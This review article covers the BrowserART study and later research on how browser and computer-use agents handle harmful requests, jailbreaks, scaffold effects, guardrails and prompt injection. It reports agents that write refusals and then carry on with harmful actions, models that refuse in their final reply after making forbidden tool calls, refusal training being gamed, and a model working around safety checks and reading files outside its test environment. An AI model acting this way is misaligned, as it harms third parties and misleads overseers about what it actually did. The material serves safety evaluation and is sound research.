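A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Kumar and colleagues tried four jailbreaks from earlier research on chatbots. One was a fixed introduction telling the agent that its actions would have no real consequences. Two ended the request with a fixed string of characters that a computer search had found to work on other models. For the fourth, people reworded the requests, for example by presenting them as fiction.

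The researchers applied each technique only to tasks the agent had refused, so the scores include tasks it had attempted when asked directly. GPT-4o had already attempted 74 tasks, and rewording led it to attempt 24 of the remaining 26, for a total of 98. Claude 3 Opus was the most resistant, but it still attempted 29 of the 89 tasks it had first refused.

A low attack success rate (ASR) on direct requests did not guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. The Llama 3.1 agent had the lowest ASR on direct requests, at 10%. None of the fixed texts raised it above 23%, but human rewording raised it to 73%.

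Human rewording was the most effective technique against every agent. The comparison favours it somewhat, because people wrote three sets of rewordings, while each automated technique used a single text for all tasks. Kumar and colleagues expect automated attacks to do better with more computing power.

When a task counted as attempted if any method worked, the ASR was 100% for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, 66% for o1-preview (68% in the paper's introduction, but 66% in its results table) and 41% for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's API also let developers write the opening words of Claude's reply. When the researchers combined this with human rewording, the Opus agent attempted 90% of the tasks and the Sonnet agent 99%. The main comparison excludes these figures because it covers only changes to the user's request.

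The jailbreak results show that techniques developed for chatbots also work on browser agents. The researchers report no scores for the same techniques on the chat versions, so we can't tell from these results whether agents are easier to jailbreak. The evidence for a difference between chat and browser comes from the direct asks.

### Testing two possible causes

An agent receives far more text than a chatbot and has tools. Either difference might have weakened the refusals, so the researchers tested each separately.

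To test the effect of input length, the researchers put the code of a Wikipedia page, about 25,000 tokens, before each chat request. Gemini's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 5% to 8%. The ASR of the other seven models fell slightly, with GPT-4o's dropping from 12% to 8%. Long input alone is therefore not enough to produce the gap between chat and browser agents.

The conference version adds a test in which the models received dummy tools, such as ones for sending an email or posting a tweet, together with the browser versions of the tasks. The models resisted about as well as they had in chat, so the change in wording between the chat and browser tasks probably didn't cause the gap. The result also weakens the objection that the chatbots merely lacked the means to act, although dummy tools can't reproduce everything an agent can do on a website.

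These controls do not rule out several explanations. The Wikipedia page was unrelated to the request, whereas an agent reads pages that are relevant to its task and change after each action. OpenHands also adds its own instructions and a growing record of earlier steps. Kumar and colleagues did not remove these elements one at a time, and an effect might appear only when several of them occur together. They leave it to future work to establish how much each part of the agent contributes.

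### Agents that refused and then acted

When the researchers read some of the agents' records, they found cases in which an agent wrote a refusal and then carried on with the task:

- The GPT-4o agent had to research how to smuggle cash out of the United States. It wrote twice that it couldn't assist, and then went on to click the search button.
- The o1-mini agent had to open a TikTok account with false personal details. After three refusals it set about filling in a fake name, and then refused again.
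- The o1-preview agent had to get into another person's account by answering a security question. It refused five times, then looked for a different question that it might be able to answer.

In chat, a refusal normally ends the exchange, because the reply is all the model produces. These agents got more turns after refusing and could act on any of them. If a model refused 95% of the time at each step, independently of earlier steps, it would refuse at all ten steps, the limit in the jailbreak experiments, in only about 60% of runs. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows how a model that nearly always refuses could still produce an unsafe agent.

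Kumar and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that the models may have learned to game their refusal training. If a reward model gives a high score to replies that contain an apology and a refusal, a language model can earn that score by producing the right words, and the training wouldn't teach it to stop acting on the request. The researchers had no access to the commercial models' training, and they don't report how often agents refused and then acted.

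The behaviour also matters for scoring, because a program that searched the record for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have classed these runs as safe. The instructions for the GPT-4o judge avoid this by counting a harmful act even if warnings or caveats accompany it.

### Two hypotheses about refusal training

Kumar and colleagues propose two reasons why refusals became less reliable in the browser. Both are hypotheses that the experiments did not test directly.

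One possible explanation is that refusal training mostly uses short conversations, while an agent has to deal with page contents and a history of actions. The paper cites other studies in which complicated inputs made models easier to jailbreak. The Wikipedia control counts against the idea that length alone is to blame, but not against the idea that a complex and changing context makes a harmful request harder to recognise.

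The other possible explanation is that refusal training contains too few examples of harmful tasks for agents. Developers want a model to refuse harmful requests and stay useful, and they can't foresee every way people will use it. A model might then learn to refuse to write a phishing email but not to refuse a series of clicks with the same purpose. This would fit the finding that several of the safer agents failed mostly on harmful interactions. It explains less clearly why GPT-4o's agent also produced a lot of harmful content that the same model refused to write in chat.

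If the second hypothesis is right, training a model to refuse harmful tasks inside a browser should reduce the gap. The researchers could not check this because they tested finished models and did not train any.

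## What the BrowserART findings imply for agent safety

BrowserART supports a short argument about how to judge the safety of an agent:

1. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mainly in chat, and mostly test them there.
2. An agent reads different inputs from a chatbot, and its outputs are actions.
3. The same model can refuse a request in chat and act on it as an agent.
4. Refusals in chat are therefore not enough evidence that an agent is safe.

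A good safety score in chat doesn't guarantee that a model will be safe as a browser agent. The main evidence is that GPT-4o attempted 12 of BrowserART's harmful tasks in chat and 74 in the browser, and one such case is enough to rule out a guarantee. It is unclear why this happens and whether it still happens with newer models.

The first premise is less true than it was in 2024. Anthropic now tests how its models respond to malicious requests when they write code or operate a computer, and it summarises the results in the system card it publishes with each model. Evaluations elsewhere still focus on the model alone. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which ignored the product around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that giving a model access to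 tools can significantly change what red-teamers find.

### Is the cause the model or the scaffold?

The BrowserART team could not say which part of the agent weakened its refusals. To find out, Chiang and colleagues at the University of Maryland started with GPT-4o in chat and added the parts of OpenHands, BrowserART's scaffold, step by step. They gave each version ten harmful requests, three times each. The table shows percentages of each version's 30 runs.

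| Version of GPT-4o | Refused and stopped | Completed the harmful task |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | Could not act |
| Task also placed in the system prompt | 93.3 | Could not act |
| Actions chosen one at a time | 73.3 | Could not act |
| Page contents and action history added (full agent) | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Full agent on real websites | 10.0 | 3.3 |

OpenHands copies the user's task into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, so that the agent keeps track of the goal. Chiang and colleagues suspect that refusal training rarely covers harmful requests placed there. On its own, this placement affected only two runs. But when the task appeared only in the user's message, GPT-4o refused every time, even with instructions to reply with browser actions. This fits BrowserART's finding that dummy tools made little difference.

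With the task in the system prompt, GPT-4o refused more often when it had to plan all its actions in advance (83.3%) than when it chose them one at a time (73.3%). The purpose of a task may be easier to recognise from a full plan than from a single click. OpenHands has a model reword the user's request, sometimes in milder terms. Removing that step raised the full agent's refusal rate from 53.3% to 66.7%, but the agent completed just as many harmful tasks.

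The paper's headline figure, that the agent followed malicious requests 46.6% of the time, counts every run without a refusal, including those in which the agent didn't finish the task. The sample is also small, so a difference of ten percentage points amounts to three runs. The researchers added the main parts in only one order and tested only one model, so it is uncertain how much each part contributed to the effect. The overall fall in refusals is much harder to attribute to chance.

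So both the model and the scaffold affect how often an agent refuses. In BrowserART, eight models in the same scaffold attempted between 10% and 74% of the tasks, and here one model's refusals fell by almost half when the scaffold changed. A company building an agent on someone else's model may therefore be able to make the agent safer by changing where the task appears, without retraining the model.

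Chiang and colleagues found agents less willing to cause harm on imitation websites than on real ones. They had expected the reverse, since a fictional setting can make models more willing in chat. On real websites GPT-4o refused and stopped in only 10% of runs. In another 23.3% it refused and then carried on, a behaviour that the BrowserART team had noticed but not counted. It completed few harmful tasks there because it had trouble with the more complicated pages, but this is little reassurance, since better agents will find those pages easier. BrowserART counts attempts, so its imitation sites may have understated how often agents would try to do harm on real ones.

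### Newer models on BrowserART

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran BrowserART on seven models. They focused mainly on agents that store notes on how they completed earlier tasks and look up the most relevant ones for each new task. The model itself stays the same. All the notes in this test came from harmless tasks, such as finding information on a website. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the five models that also went through a control experiment.

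| Model | Without notes | With notes | With other text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

When the researchers replaced the notes with longer general instructions as a control, the ASR stayed within three points of its starting value, so the cause must be the notes' content rather than their length. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had become unsafe and found that most of the notes gave it a procedure for completing a task but didn't show when to stop. Claude's increase of five tasks could be chance, but every model moved in the same direction. An agent that passes a safety test before release could therefore become less safe through ordinary use.

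GPT-4o's lower score, 37% compared with 74% in the original study, doesn't show that the model had become safer. Zhao and colleagues used different scaffolds, and Chiang's experiment shows how much that can matter. An agent that can't use its scaffold properly also gets a lower ASR, even if it refuses nothing. In some of Zhao's cases, the notes made an agent more dangerous just by fixing a formatting problem that had kept it from acting. The user's location can also affect the score because some tasks start on the real Google Search, where Invariant Labs found that agents browsing from Europe often got stuck on cookie pop-ups.

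Comparisons within Zhao's table are more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted less than half as many tasks as GPT-4o under the same conditions. However, the BrowserART tasks had been public for about a year when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so they may have been in its training data, which could have lowered its count. The table shows that newer models still attempt harmful tasks in a browser, but because it covers only agents, it doesn't show how many fewer they would have attempted in chat.

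### Refusals that don't prevent the action

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) provides more direct evidence on newer models by comparing what a model wrote with what it did in the same run. The study tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces such as a drug company and a law practice. The models had tools for tasks like searching patient records, and a program checked every tool call against fixed rules. Most of the harmful requests used a jailbreak, but some were made directly.

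Some tests used a system prompt that told the model to check whether an action was authorised and to explain any refusal instead of using the tools. Even so, in 219 of these runs, about 5%, the model refused in its final reply but had made a forbidden tool call. All six models did this. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 final replies but had made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79%. For Claude, the share was 7%.

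Some of these cases are more serious than others. The final reply comes after the tool calls, so a model that opened a patient's file and then refused to share its contents counts the same as one that exported the file. BrowserART's agents did the reverse when they refused first and then acted.

With a neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. However, Claude used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. This is a little harsh, because not using tools is often the right response to a harmful request.

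Anthropic's own tests don't show steady progress either. According to HackerNoon, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88.34% of malicious computer-use requests without extra safeguards, nearly the same as Opus 4.5 (88.39%). Sonnet 4.5 refused 86.08% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 77.68%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their refusal rates for malicious coding and computer use as comparable to those of recent Claude models. Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, according to its *System Card* (2026), though it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Anthropic tested it without the additional safeguards used in its products, so customers may see more refusals.

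### Training and instructions

The BrowserART team suggested that refusal training contains too few agent tasks. If so, the obvious remedy is to add some, though indirect evidence suggests that this may also make agents refuse more harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic reports that it also refuses legitimate ones more often. Zhao and colleagues saw the same trade-off without any training. When the stored notes included past refusals, agents did less harm but also began to refuse harmless tasks. BrowserART can't detect this problem because all its tasks are harmful, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

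Better instructions are an easier option. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, the safety prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. All six models improved, but four still made forbidden calls in more than a third of runs.

### Guardrails

A guardrail is a separate check that can block an agent's input or action. Invariant Labs, which sells agent security tools, added two guardrails to OpenHands and ran BrowserART again. Without guardrails, the agent carried out 67 of the 100 harmful tasks. The first guardrail checked any text the agent was about to type into a page, which reduced the number to 38. It missed some harmful tasks, such as an email in which the agent posed as a supplier, because the text itself didn't look harmful. The second guardrail checked the user's request by itself, and with both in place the agent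 carried out none of the tasks.

The model that ran the agent also performed the checks. The second check in effect moves the request from the browser back into something like a chat, where the model recognises the harm. This supports the third premise: the model had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it while browsing.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Invariant Labs counted a task as safe whenever a check was triggered, and reported no results for harmless tasks. A check that blocked every request would have scored just as well. The company also left testing the guardrails against jailbreaks for future work.

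In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead rated the possible consequences of each action. Annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as safe, low-risk (such as adding an item to a shopping cart) or high-risk (such as sending an email). The leading models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training on the labels raised the share that a small Qwen model recognised from 20% to 76%. Zheng and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use, and point out that even 95% would let one risky action in 20 through.

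When WebGuard detects a risky action, the agent pauses and asks the user to approve it. That could prevent a serious mistake, but it doesn't protect against the users in BrowserART, who want the harm and would approve the action.

Guardrails also don't change what the model tries to do. When Cartagena and Teixeira had software block forbidden tool calls, the share of runs in which private data appeared in the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points with a neutral prompt. The models kept attempting forbidden calls about as often as before, so any forbidden call the software missed would still have gone through.

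### Safety of the whole system

Zifan Wang, the last author of BrowserART, was also the first author of Scale's red-teaming roadmap, in which he and his colleagues argue that researchers should test more than the model. They distinguish the model from the product built on it and from the wider system, which includes monitoring, staff and users. A company that monitors its system can notice and ban a user who keeps rewording a refused request. BrowserART had no such monitoring, so the near-total success of its jailbreaks against GPT-4o may overstate what one person could do with a well-monitored product. This objection is weaker for requests made without a jailbreak, because GPT-4o's agent usually attempted those the first time.

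Providers can't monitor models that people download and run themselves, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Wang and colleagues note that a little further training is generally enough to remove such a model's safeguards.

The roadmap also recommends testing each safeguard separately as well as in combination, since two safeguards that miss the same harms are no better than one. This is a concern for Invariant Labs' design, in which the agent and its guardrails share a model and could share its blind spots. The roadmap is a position paper and doesn't measure how much system-level safety would help. It also acknowledges that realistic tests of agents take a lot of engineering, because researchers have to build the websites, accounts and other software an agent would use.

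### When the user is not the attacker

BrowserART tests whether an agent refuses a user who wants to do harm. A model that does this well may still fail to resist prompt injection, where the user is honest but somebody else has planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The planted request may look harmless, such as forwarding a document, so the agent has to recognise that it didn't come from the user.

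Tests of prompt injection have produced conflicting results. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites an Anthropic test in which the success rate of browser attacks fell from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. In Saban's own browser tests, none of 140 handwritten attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Yet *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 78.79%.

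The most likely explanation is the difference in effort put into the attacks. Saban used fixed texts and, in a further experiment, made random additions to them, with at most five tries each. Chen and colleagues started with injections found on real websites. These also rarely worked in their original form, but a program then analyzed each failure and rewrote the attack until it succeeded or the attempts ran out. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe against someone who can keep adapting them.

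Saban also found that resistance in the browser didn't carry over to programming. When the malicious instructions were in files that a coding agent loads as guidance, the most effective method succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6, and the success rate against GPT-5.4 reached 79%. These results extend BrowserART's argument to other kinds of agent. If developers have concentrated on protecting browsers, as Saban suggests, each new use of a model needs its own tests.

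Separate detectors can look for injections, but some models in Chen's study recognised an injection when asked to look for it and still followed the same one during a task. Detectors also raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages, while a much smaller model trained to detect injections wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.4%, depending on the page format.

BrowserART tests only how agents respond to harmful requests, so it would not reveal agents misbehaving when nobody has asked them to. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks to finish a user's task. An external tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions,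 as low rather than very low. It says recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests have made it less certain.
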